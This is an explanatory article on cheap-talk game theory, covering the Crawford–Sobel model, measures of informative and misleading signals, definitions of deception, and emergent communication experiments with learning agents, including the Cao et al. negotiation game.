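# How shared and conflicting rewards determine what learning agents tell each other

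## What cheap-talk theory predicts when interests diverge

Communication often begins when one side knows something and the other has to act. Game theorists model this situation with sender-receiver games. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of laboratory experiments, list philosophy, linguistics, economics, political science and theoretical biology among the fields that have found such games useful. Machine learning researchers now run them with artificial agents, which receive a numerical reward for each outcome and shift towards behaviour that has scored well. In many of these experiments the messages mean nothing at first, and they acquire a meaning only if the rewards lead both agents to adopt one.

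Whether an informed agent sends useful messages depends heavily on how far its rewards agree with the listener's. Agents that share every gain and loss both benefit from clear signals. When one agent's gain is the other's loss, the informed agent has no reason to send anything useful, and the listener has no reason to trust what it hears. Most dealings fall between these extremes. For example, a seller and a buyer may both want a sale but disagree about the price. In the early 1980s, economists worked out what rational players would do in these mixed cases, and their results are the benchmark for experiments with learning agents.

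### A matching game with two states

One player, the sender, observes information called the state and picks a message. The other player, the receiver, sees the message but not the state, and picks an action. The state and the action together determine what each player earns. The message doesn't directly affect anyone's earnings or commit anyone to anything, and the receiver can't verify it. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

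The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games with a story from the American Revolution, which Blume and colleagues retell. The sexton of Old North Church hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Paul Revere uses the signal to decide whether to go home, warn the countryside that British troops are coming by land, or warn that they are coming by sea. The two men want the same thing. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) uses an even smaller game of shared interests. The state is low or high with equal probability, there are two messages and two actions, and both players earn 2 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

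If the sender uses one message for the low state and the other for the high state, and the receiver interprets them correctly, both earn 2 every time. The reversed code works just as well, since only convention links a message to a state. Each of these pairs of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone.

The game also has a much worse equilibrium, in which the sender tosses a coin to choose its message, the receiver tosses a coin to choose its action, and each earns 1 on average. The receiver cannot gain by using the messages, because they do not depend on the state, and the sender cannot gain by making them informative, because the receiver ignores them. Game theorists call such messages babbling. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when, as here, the players' interests are identical. To get out of it, both players must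 change their strategies at once.

Now the receiver's payoffs stay the same, but the sender gets 2 whenever the receiver picks the high action, whatever the state. If one message led to the high action more often than the other, the sender would send it in both states and it would carry no information, so only babbling remains. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) discusses this case alongside zero-sum games, in which every equilibrium gives both players the same payoffs as babbling. Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that cheap talk works differently under common and opposed interests, and according to Wolitzky, the cases in between prompted the model economists now use.

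Blume and colleagues give an example of such a case, a game with three equally likely states. Each cell below gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 9, 5 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 5 | 8, 8 |

The receiver always wants the action whose number matches the state. The sender would like to pass off state 2 as state 1 and state 3 as state 2, but not state 3 as state 1, because action 1 gives it a payoff of zero in state 3. Complete honesty cannot last, because a sender in state 2 would switch to the message for state 1 and get 9 instead of 8. A coarser form of honesty can last, in which the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3, and the receiver responds with actions 1 and 3 respectively. The receiver then gets 7 on average, compared with about 4.3 without any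 information, and the sender also gains.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of partial conflict in a way that lets its degree vary. In the version that most applications use, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver picks a number a and loses (a − θ)², so it wants the action to equal the state. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants the action to be higher than the state by b. This difference between the actions the two players want is called the bias. At b = 0 their interests are identical.

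Full honesty is not an equilibrium when the sender has any positive bias b. If the receiver believed every report, a sender in state θ would report θ + b and get the action it wants.

That argument relies on the sender being able to shade the truth by a small amount. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. A sender in state 0 that claims 1/4 cuts its loss from (3/16)² to (1/16)², so it lies. If the bias were below 1/8, half the gap between neighbouring states, even the smallest lie would lead to an action further from the sender's ideal than the truth would, and full honesty would be an equilibrium. For any fixed bias, full honesty stops being an equilibrium once the grid of states is fine enough. This matters for computer experiments, which often use a handful of states (six, in the game that simple learners play).

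On the continuous scale, the sender can credibly reveal at most which interval the state lies in. Economists call this a partition equilibrium, and deriving it for squared losses takes only school algebra.

If the receiver learns only that the state lies in some interval, its best action is the average of the states in that interval, which is the midpoint because all values are equally likely.

Of any two actions the sender can bring about, it prefers the one closer to θ + b. This is the lower action in low states and the higher action in high states, with a single switching point, so the states that lead to the same action form an interval. At the switching point, θ + b lies halfway between the two actions. The lower action is an average of states below the switching point, so it is no higher than θ. The midpoint is therefore at least b above the lower action, and the higher action is at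 least 2b above the lower one, so only a finite number of such actions fit between 0 and 1.

It remains to find the cut points. Call them θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_N = 1, where N is the number of intervals. A sender exactly at a cut point θₙ must be indifferent between the action for the interval below and the action for the interval above. Otherwise senders just to one side of the cut would want to change their message. Indifference means that the two midpoints are equally far from θₙ + b:

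(θₙ + b) − (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 = (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 − (θₙ + b)

Multiplying by 2 and rearranging gives

(θₙ₊₁ − θₙ) = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length w, the lengths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the scale from 0 to 1:

N·w + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since w must be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. If this inequality holds, solving for w gives such an equilibrium.

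Crawford and Sobel proved that, for a much wider class of payoffs, all equilibria are partitions of this kind, there is a largest possible number of intervals, and every smaller number is also possible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

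When b = 0.1, a case that Gordon and colleagues also use, two intervals are possible because 2 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than 1. Three are not, because 2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.2, which exceeds 1. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so the sender reveals only whether the state lies below or above 0.3, and the receiver responds with an action of 0.15 or 0.65. A sender in state 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Senders in lower states, such as 0.2, prefer the low action and those in higher states, such as 0.4, prefer the high one, so no sender gains by switching messages.

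The receiver's average loss within an interval of length w is w²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability w, so the expected loss over both intervals is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Under babbling, the receiver always plays 0.5 and its expected loss is 1/12, about 0.083. Communication therefore removes well over half of the receiver's error, even though the sender wants to exaggerate in every state. The sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus b², which is 0.041 here and 0.093 under babbling. Before either player knows the state, both therefore rank the equilibria in the same order.

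The low message is much more precise than the high one. An upward-biased sender gains nothing by understating the state, so a low report is credible and can cover a narrow range. The same sender would like the receiver to believe the state is high even when it isn't, so a high report is credible only if it covers a wide range.

### How information shrinks as the bias grows

The same formulas give the most informative equilibrium at other values of b.

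| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut points | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |

As b rises, the fourth interval disappears at b = 1/24, the third at 1/12 and the second at 1/4, and from there on babbling is the only equilibrium. The receiver's loss rises without jumps, because the lowest interval shrinks towards nothing as b approaches each threshold, so almost no information is lost when it disappears. Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) give the general results that the largest possible number of intervals falls as b rises and that, for a fixed number of intervals, both players' expected payoffs fall too. An experimenter who raises the conflict in small increments should therefore expect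 messages to become gradually less informative, and to carry no information at all well before the players' interests are completely opposed. At b = 1/4, the sender and the receiver still largely agree that high states call for high actions.

In an equilibrium the sender may well exaggerate, and Gordon and colleagues find that the equilibrium their method selects uses only the highest messages available. But the receiver knows the sender's strategy and corrects for the exaggeration, so averaged over all states it never does worse than it would with no messages. It can still do worse in a single round. For example, with b = 0.1 and a true state of 0.31, the high message moves the receiver from 0.5 to 0.65, further from the truth. If listening made the receiver worse off on average, it would do better to ignore the messages, so the two players would not be in equilibrium. If an experiment produces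 steady deception, either learning has not settled or something keeps the receiver from replying optimally.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, disagree both with economists who think communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and with those who think cheap talk is never credible. The Crawford–Sobel model contradicts both views. When the sender's bias b is 0, the efficient outcome is possible, but so is babbling. When b is above 1/4, nothing the sender reports is credible. Between these values, the sender can credibly say some things but not others.

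All these thresholds come from a model with one dimension, in which the sender always wants to push the receiver the same way. With more than one dimension, the two can have shared interests that are not obvious at first. Wolitzky's lecture includes an example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same amount from either sale and nothing otherwise, so it wants to sell regardless of the goods' quality. Still, it can credibly report which good is better, because it does not mind which one the buyer takes. If the buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this report raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also makes the buyer better off. Wolitzky cautions that such equilibria may not be robust. The seller is indifferent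 between its messages, so a small private preference for selling one good over the other could determine what it reports.

Cheap-talk predictions also depend on the sender being unable to prove its claims. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, consider a sender that can prove the state is no lower than its true value. In the highest state, the sender would provide the proof because it wants a higher action than any it gets by talking. Once the highest state is revealed this way, the sender in the next highest state gains by doing the same, and so on until every state is revealed. A channel that lets agents verify something therefore creates a different game, even if the rewards are the same.

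### Which equilibrium players reach

At b = 0.05 the model has three equilibria, with one, two and three intervals. Blume and colleagues point out that equilibrium analysis leaves open whether players reach an equilibrium, how they do so, and which one they reach. The firm result is an upper limit on how much information can pass. Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias, so a pair of agents that stops communicating does not contradict the theory. The prediction that closer interests bring better communication also assumes that players reach the most informative equilibrium or something close to it.

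Crawford and Sobel defended that assumption by arguing that both players prefer the most informative equilibrium before the state is known, so it is the natural one to expect. Chen and colleagues find this unconvincing because a sender that already knows the state may disagree. For example, when b = 0.1, a sender in state 0.4 wants an action of 0.5. It gets exactly that in the babbling equilibrium, but gets 0.65 in the two-interval equilibrium.

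The standard game-theoretic tools for discarding implausible equilibria also fail to rule out babbling, in which the sender's messages carry no information. These tools restrict what the receiver can believe after a message that the sender would never send in equilibrium. In a cheap-talk game, the sender can babble by picking at random from all available messages, so no such message exists.

Chen and colleagues propose a different test, which they call "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium fails if a sender in the lowest state would rather have the receiver know the truth than accept the equilibrium action. The idea is that a sender with an upward bias should be able to reveal the lowest state convincingly, because nobody would want to fake that message. With b = 0.1, a sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.1. If the receiver knew the truth, it would choose 0, an error of 0.1. Babbling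 leads to an action of 0.5, an error of 0.4, so it fails. The two-interval equilibrium leads to an action of 0.15, an error of 0.05, so it passes.

In the uniform model with squared losses, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test. Chen and colleagues also show that the test follows from small, realistic changes to the model, such as a slight chance that the sender always tells the truth and the receiver always believes the message, or a slight penalty for lying. But these results require that senders in higher states never send lower messages. Without that condition, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, any equilibrium, including babbling, can survive the slight chance of honesty.

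Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993), in *Evolutionary Stability in Games of Communication*, asked which outcomes persist in a population when newcomers with different strategies keep arriving. When sender and receiver have common interests, the outcomes that meet the paper's stability condition are efficient. For games of partial common interest, the paper defines "entry resistant" sets, roughly sets of strategies that newcomers cannot profitably break up. The outcome without communication never belongs to such a set, which counts against babbling but does not determine which informative outcome persists. Chen and colleagues think such arguments have only limited power in the Crawford–Sobel model, again because senders in different states want different equilibria.

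Of the three, the argument of Gordon and colleagues comes closest to a theory of learning. They let each player repeatedly switch to the best reply to the other's latest strategy, and they assume that both players respect an order on the messages, so that higher messages go with higher states and higher actions. Suppose b = 0.1, there are two messages, and the players start out babbling, with every sender using the high message. The receiver answers it with 0.5. Because of the order, the receiver would take the unused low message to come from the lowest state and answer it with 0. Senders in states below 0.15 therefore prefer the low message, so they stop babbling. The receiver adjusts its two actions to 0.075 and 0.575, which moves the senders' switching point up to 0.225. The next round moves it to about 0.26, and every further round halves the remaining distance to 0.3, the cut of the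 two-interval equilibrium.

Gordon and colleagues prove that this happens from any starting point in the uniform model with squared losses, provided there are at least as many messages as intervals. If more than one equilibrium in a model passes Chen and colleagues' test, the end point can depend on where the players begin.

An agent that learns from reward differs from these players in two ways. It observes only the rewards from its own choices, so it does not work out a best reply to the other side's whole strategy, and its symbols usually start with no order. The order matters in the two-state matching game. Gordon and colleagues show that if reversed codes are ruled out, so that "high" can never stand for the low state, eliminating dominated strategies (those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse) leaves only the efficient outcome. If reversed codes are allowed,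 the same elimination removes nothing, so the coin-tossing equilibrium survives even though the two players agree about everything.

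## How to tell informative, empty and misleading messages apart

An experiment with learning agents produces a record of states, messages, actions and rewards. The messages have no agreed meaning, so researchers have to infer from this record whether the agents are communicating. The several measures they use can give conflicting results for the same pair of agents.

### A sender that lies half the time

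Suppose a sender sees which of two equally likely states, A or B, has occurred, and a receiver earns 1 for guessing the state and 0 otherwise. The sender always says "A" in state A, and says "A" or "B" with equal probability in state B. A receiver that knows this treats "B" as proof of state B. It hears "A" in three quarters of the rounds, and the state is A in two thirds of those.

| State | Message | Share of rounds | Belief in the true state, before and after | Information about the true state |
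|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "A" | 1/2 | 1/2 → 2/3 | +0.42 bits |
| B | "A" | 1/4 | 1/2 → 1/3 | −0.58 bits |
| B | "B" | 1/4 | 1/2 → 1 | +1 bit |

The measure in the last column comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's book *Signals* (2010). It is the base-2 logarithm of the belief after the message divided by the belief before it, so it is negative when the message makes the truth look less likely. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects that judging signals one at a time obscures their role in connecting states to actions, and he prefers a measure that covers sender and receiver together. Averaged over all rounds, the values in the table come to 0.31 bits. This average is the mutual information between state and message:

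I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) · log₂ [p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m))]

Two equally likely states have an entropy, or total uncertainty, of one bit, so dividing by the entropy also gives 0.31 here. On this scale, babbling scores 0 and a fully honest code scores 1.

The messages are therefore informative on average, but "A" is misleading when the sender says it in state B, because it raises the receiver's belief that the state is A from 1/2 to 2/3.

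The receiver does best by believing what it hears, and it then guesses right 75% of the time instead of 50%. To check for information without relying on the receiver, a researcher can train a classifier, a program that learns to predict a hidden fact from the messages. If it is more accurate than a classifier trained without the messages, the messages carry information. But messages can also carry information without improving accuracy, because they may not change the best guess. For example, if one state has a prior probability of 75% and the messages move it to 90% or 60% equally often, the best guess is the same after either message. Accuracy stays at 75%, although the messages carry about 0.09 bits.

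### What a gain in reward shows

The most common test compares the agents' reward with and without a channel. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) recommends training a separate set of agents without the channel. If the channel is instead cut after training, the agents' reward may fall because they have never received blank messages, even if the original messages carried no information.

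In a pure sender-receiver game, information can reach the receiver only through the messages, so a reward above the no-communication level is good evidence that it did. Sometimes the rules determine that level. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which the receiver picks a point on a circle and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. An uninformed guess is 90° away on average, so an average loss below 90° for either agent is evidence of information transfer. When both agents also act in a shared environment, the absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because they may have found a convention that earns as much without messages.

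High reward doesn't show that agents interpret messages in the same way, either. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) gave senders and receivers equal rewards but did not let the sender see the receiver's action. The agents always learned to coordinate perfectly, but sometimes a sender would have responded to its own signal differently from its partner. This can happen when two partners use the same signal for different states, because each needs to learn only the other's code. Agents with such mismatched codes could not coordinate successfully with newcomers. Agents reliably developed shared interpretations when there were at least three of them and they all interacted with one another.

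### Signalling without listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change the other agent's behaviour. Most of the measures they surveyed detect only signalling.

Researchers trained pairs of neural networks on games with random payoffs that changed every round. Both agents saw both payoff tables, exchanged symbols and then acted simultaneously. The researchers computed speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In games with two actions per player it averaged 0.19, compared with 0.001 for random messages. With eight actions it was 0.54, compared with 0.016. The agents therefore seemed to be announcing their plans.

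The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. In the two-action games, speaker consistency was 0.20 both with and without the scrambling, and the average reward was 1.42 with it and 1.43 without. An agent's messages therefore predicted its own actions equally well even when the other agent never saw them.

A measure called the causal influence of communication confirmed that the agents mostly ignored each other's messages. To compute it, the researcher holds a game fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn, and calculates how much the other agent's choice probabilities change. In the two-action games, messages with no effect score 1.386 on the paper's scale, and the trained agents averaged 1.408. The score was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. Classifiers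 also predicted an agent's action about as well without its message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained that information.

The correlation came from the design of the networks. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. These layers learn to sort games by the action they call for, so even an untrained message output partly reflects that sorting. Without training that output, speaker consistency was still 0.17 in the two-action games. With separate networks for actions and messages, it fell to 0.03 in those games but was still 0.12 in the four-action games. Lowe and colleagues expect this failure could occur wherever agents share layers in this way, which is common, though they don't claim it is frequent.

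Listening has to be tested separately in each game. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other picks the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to the same announcement varies from game to game, so averaged over many games, the announcement and the reply look unrelated even though the second agent always listens.

An agent can also react to messages that carry no information, such as symbols that the other side picks at random. Martínez treats the sender's and receiver's strategies together as a single channel from states to actions and measures the mutual information between the two. In a pure sender-receiver game, this is zero if the messages don't depend on the state or the actions don't depend on the messages. In the two-state example, it is 0.31 bits if the receiver believes the messages and zero if it ignores them.

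### Why a receiver that knows the sender's strategy cannot lose by listening

In an equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model, listening never costs the receiver anything on average. The same is true of any sender strategy in any cheap-talk game, even outside equilibrium, as long as the receiver knows the strategy and responds best to it. After any message, the receiver can still choose the action it would have taken without messages. Its best reply to that message must do at least as well as that action, averaged over the states in which the sender uses the message. Adding up over all messages gives

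Σₘ maxₐ Σₛ p(s) σ(m|s) u(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(s, a)

where σ(m|s) is the probability that the sender sends m in state s, and u is the receiver's payoff. The left side is what the receiver earns by listening and the right side is what it earns without messages. The sender's payoff appears on neither side, so the result holds whatever the sender wants.

The receiver's gain from informative messages can still be zero. Suppose the sender is a seller and the receiver a buyer. State A means that the product is good and state B that it is bad. The buyer earns 1 from a good product, loses 3 on a bad one, and gets 0 if it doesn't buy. The seller uses the same strategy as before, so its messages still carry 0.31 bits. After "A", buying loses 1/3 on average, because the product is still bad one time in three. A buyer that knows the seller's strategy therefore never buys and earns 0, the same as without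 messages. A naive buyer that always believes the message buys three quarters of the time and loses 0.25 per round on average.

Messages can therefore keep harming a receiver only if it does not respond to them in the best way. The receiver may be naive, like this buyer, or it may lag behind a sender that keeps changing its code. In the guessing game, if an honest sender suddenly swaps its two messages, a receiver still using the old code gets every guess wrong until it adapts. The receiver's learning may also be too limited to find the best reply, as with the simple learners that end up with less than the babbling payoff in the classic cheap-talk game.

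The argument takes the sender's strategy as given and assumes that the sender only sends messages. If both sides act, opening a channel can change how the other side behaves, and a player may be better off without it.

### The dispute over deceptive signals

Philosophers disagree about when a message counts as deceptive. Skyrms wanted a definition that would cover animals and even bacteria, so he avoided referring to intentions. According to his proposal, which Fallis and Lewis quote in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, a message is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. It is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Skyrms illustrates this with a game that has three equally likely states. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

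| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender uses one message in states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with action 3. It uses another message in state 3, and the receiver responds with action 2. The first message is deceptive in state 2 by Skyrms's definition. It raises the probability of state 1, which is not the actual state, from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender gets 10 and the receiver gets 8, whereas they would get 2 and 10 if the receiver knew the state.

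Fallis and Lewis reply with an example in which a ball is hidden under one of three cups. If you lift the third cup and find nothing, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, including for the wrong cup. You have learned something true, and nobody would say that the empty cup misled you. Skyrms's message shifts the probabilities in the same way. Skyrms had used a modified version of the game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception is possible. Fallis objects in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015) that the messages in that version only leave the receiver less well informed than it could have been.

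Fallis and Lewis would call a message misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Suppose a sender uses the first of three messages in 7/9 of cases when the state is 1 and in 2/9 when the state is 2. It uses the second message in 2/9 of cases in state 1 and 7/9 in state 2, and the third only in state 3. In state 2, the first message lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/3 to 2/9 and raises its probability for state 1 to 7/9. Fallis and Lewis count this as deception, and it occurs in an equilibrium. Yet the receiver responds to either of the first two messages with action 3 and earns the same as in Skyrms's version. Fallis and Lewis don't require the receiver to lose anything, because people sometimes deceive others for the good of the person deceived.

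With only two states, as in the worked example, these definitions of "misleading" agree, because any probability the true state loses must go to the one false state.

Fallis and Lewis also object to Skyrms's test of whether the sender benefits. In another of their games, a misleading message earns the sender 4, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but a different message would have earned it 12, so the misleading message could be a mistake. They look instead for something that keeps the message in use, such as an equilibrium or a learning process that reinforces it. This matters for agents that learn by trial and error, since they will sometimes mislead by accident when they pick messages at random.

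Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a use of a signal deceptive if more of it would undermine the arrangement between sender and receiver. Martínez's earlier paper, *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining information transfer. Gregory McWhirter's *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), as Fallis and Lewis explain it, counts a sender as deceptive when it benefits from using a signal differently from the average sender. A receiver whose response is best for the average sender can then lose to an unusual one, although it doesn't lose on average across the population.

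Mimicry is a difficult case for the accuracy test. Some female fireflies copy the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. Once males' responses have adjusted, the signal correctly indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby. Fallis and Lewis at first accepted the awkward conclusion that the signal was not deceptive. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, gives a new account of what signals mean, under which the mimic does mislead the male.

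### Communication and manipulation

Skyrms judges gains and losses by comparison with a receiver that knows the state. Compared with sending no messages, however, both agents gain from the supposedly deceptive messages in his game. Without messages, the receiver would choose action 2, earning 6.7 on average and giving the sender 4. With the messages, the receiver earns 8.7 and the sender 10.

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed in 1978 that an animal signals to make use of another animal's muscle power. Other biologists reserve the word "communication" for signals that benefit both sides. Noukhovitch and colleagues apply this distinction to learning agents. They call information transfer communication if it leaves both agents better off than they would be without messages, and manipulation if it leaves one of them worse off.

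Martínez argues that receivers can manipulate too, because they control the actions. Skyrms's game has another equilibrium, in which the sender uses one message in state 1 and another in states 2 and 3, and the receiver responds with actions 1 and 2, respectively. The receiver earns 10 and the sender only 4.7. The mutual information between states and actions is 0.92 bits in both equilibria, so it doesn't show who benefits more. Martínez concludes that either the receiver manipulates the sender in this equilibrium or neither player manipulates the other in either equilibrium. By the no-communication standard, neither does, because the sender would earn only 4 without messages.

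He also describes a compromise that gives each player the midpoint between its payoffs in the two equilibria. One way to achieve it uses a message that lowers the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 0.3 when state 2 is true. The message counts as misleading under both Skyrms's definition and Fallis and Lewis's, although the compromise treats both players evenly. The compromise is not an equilibrium, so self-interested players would need some way to commit to it.

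Unlike the receiver, the sender can do worse in equilibrium with messages than without them. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two messages. The receiver earns 10 for matching the state, 0 for missing it and 6 for a safe action. The sender earns 3 if the receiver plays safe, 1 if it matches the state and 0 if it misses. Without messages, the receiver plays safe and the sender gets 3. With messages, honest signalling is an equilibrium, because a lie would reduce the sender's reward from 1 to 0. The receiver then always matches the state, so it exploits the sender even though no message is misleading.

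Such exploitation can look like success on measures designed for cooperative agents. In the circle game, suppose the two targets are 150° apart and the receiver works out its own target exactly from the sender's messages. The receiver loses nothing and the sender loses 150°, which is 60° more than it would lose without communication. Their combined loss is still the lowest possible, and the messages strongly influence the receiver's actions. Noukhovitch and colleagues found runs in which receivers exploited senders. They recommend checking that each agent does better than it would without messages, and also using a criterion that favours even splits of the loss.

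## Selfish and prosocial agents in a negotiation game

Negotiators have reason both to share information and to mislead each other. If one likes cherries and the other likes peppers, both do better by finding this out, but each would still rather have all the food. Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, used a game like this to test whether neural networks that learn only from reward would exchange useful messages. They trained pairs of networks under two reward schemes and kept the rest of the game the same. Selfish agents earned the value of the items they received, and prosocial agents earned the combined value of what both received.

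### The rules

Each game starts with a pool of up to five units of each of three kinds of item, which both agents can see. Each agent also has a value from 0 to 10 for one unit of each kind, and can't see the other agent's values.

The two agents take turns, starting with Agent A. An agent can accept the other's latest offer, which ends the game. Otherwise it makes its own offer by naming how many units of each item it would keep, with the rest going to the other agent. It also writes a string of six symbols, which have no meaning when training begins.

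An offer is binding because the computer divides the pool accordingly once the other agent accepts it. The symbols are cheap talk, since an agent can send any symbols and then make any offer.

If the turns run out before anyone accepts, both agents get nothing. The limit varies at random between 4 and 10 turns. If the agents knew which turn was the last, whoever made the final offer could demand almost everything, because the other agent would have to choose between very little and nothing.

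Cao and colleagues ran four versions of the game, in which the agents saw each other's offers, each other's symbols, both or neither. When offers are hidden, the agents still make them and the computer still enforces them, so an agent that accepts one agrees to a division it hasn't seen.

### Training

Each agent learned separately to maximise

E[Rᵢ] + c·H(πᵢ)

where Rᵢ is its reward, πᵢ is its policy (the probabilities with which it picks offers, symbols and acceptance), H is the entropy of that policy and c is a weight. The second term rewards the agent for staying somewhat unpredictable, which encourages exploration. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a choice more likely when the reward that follows is above the recent average and less likely when it is below.

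Cao and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 episodes of 128 games each, or 64 million games, and repeated each training run from 20 random starting points. They tested the agents on games held out from training, with the agents always taking their most probable action instead of picking at random.

### What the pairs earned

The main measure is the pair's joint reward divided by the highest joint reward possible in that game. The pair reaches that maximum when every item goes to the agent that values it more. The table also gives the average number of turns.

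| What the agents saw of each other | Selfish pairs: share of maximum | Selfish pairs: turns | Prosocial pairs: share of maximum | Prosocial pairs: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 5.4 | 0.99 | 3.7 |
| Offers only | 0.87 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 3.1 |
| Both | 0.87 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 2.3 |

These figures are easier to interpret next to what agents could earn without information about each other. If all values between 0 and 10 are equally likely, a unit is worth 5 on average to each agent, and the higher of the two agents' values averages 6.67. If one agent takes the whole pool, the pair therefore earns about 5/6.67, or 0.75, of the maximum.

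That is close to what selfish pairs earned with symbols only (0.75) and with no channel (0.77). Cao and colleagues report that with symbols only, the agents randomly alternated in taking all the items, and the training curves oscillated as a result. The 0.75 score came from games in which one agent got everything and the other got nothing, rather than from compromise. The symbols made the negotiations longer without raising the reward.

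A prosocial agent that decides the division alone can do much better than 0.75. It can keep the items it values above 5, which are worth 7.5 to it on average, and give away the rest, which are worth 5 on average to the other agent. The pair then earns 6.25 per unit, or about 0.94 of the maximum. Prosocial pairs with no channel got 0.95, so communication could add only about 0.05. Exchanging symbols raised the score to 0.99 and made the results much more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.02.

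Agents can also communicate without symbols, so a pair with no channel may still be able to exchange information. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, that agents in such games can do this through the number of turns they take before ending the game.

Seeing each other's offers did not help prosocial pairs in the standard game (0.93 compared with 0.95 without offers). When Cao and colleagues let these pairs use all 10 turns, the pairs that saw offers beat those with no channel. They had apparently begun to use offers as a code for their values, much as bridge players use bids to describe their hands.

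Prosocial agents scored lowest, 0.92, with both channels open. These pairs could have matched the symbols-only pairs by ignoring the offers and using only the symbols. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents settled for using the offers, which already had a meaning, before the symbols acquired one. If so, the agents failed to learn the best equilibrium even though their interests were identical.

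An informal attempt to reproduce the experiment, asappresearch's *emergent-comms-negotiation* (2017), raises further doubts about how reliably prosocial pairs learn to use symbols. Its prosocial pairs scored about 0.83 with symbols only, with large fluctuations, and at least 0.90 with no channel. This is weak evidence, because some runs were still improving and the code had no separate test set. Results also depended heavily on the entropy weights. Selfish pairs with both channels scored about 0.25 with the weights used for prosocial pairs, and at least 0.80 after the experimenters reduced the weights for accepting and making offers.

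### What the symbols said

Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on the item pool and the full exchange of symbols to predict each agent's hidden values and the accepted offer. For comparison, they also predicted the offer from the pool alone and measured accuracy when the classifier received neither input.

| What the classifier predicted | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs | Neither input |
|---|---|---|---|
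| Agent A's values | 21% | 26% | 20% |
| Agent B's values | 25% | 81% | 20% |
| Accepted offer, with symbols | 94% | 80% | 17% |
| Accepted offer, from the pool alone | 94% | 57% | – |

In prosocial pairs, the symbols revealed most of what agent B knew. They also made the accepted offer much easier to predict, which suggests that the information affected the division. In selfish pairs, the classifier predicted the offer correctly 94% of the time with or without the symbols. The agents proposed to take everything on each turn, so the offer was a copy of the pool.

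The 25% for agent B in selfish pairs is slightly above chance, but probably doesn't mean much. In prosocial pairs, agent A's symbols gave 26%, and Cao and colleagues concluded from symbol counts that agent A was not transmitting any information. Selfish agents mostly babbled, filling their messages with a single symbol whatever was in the pool.

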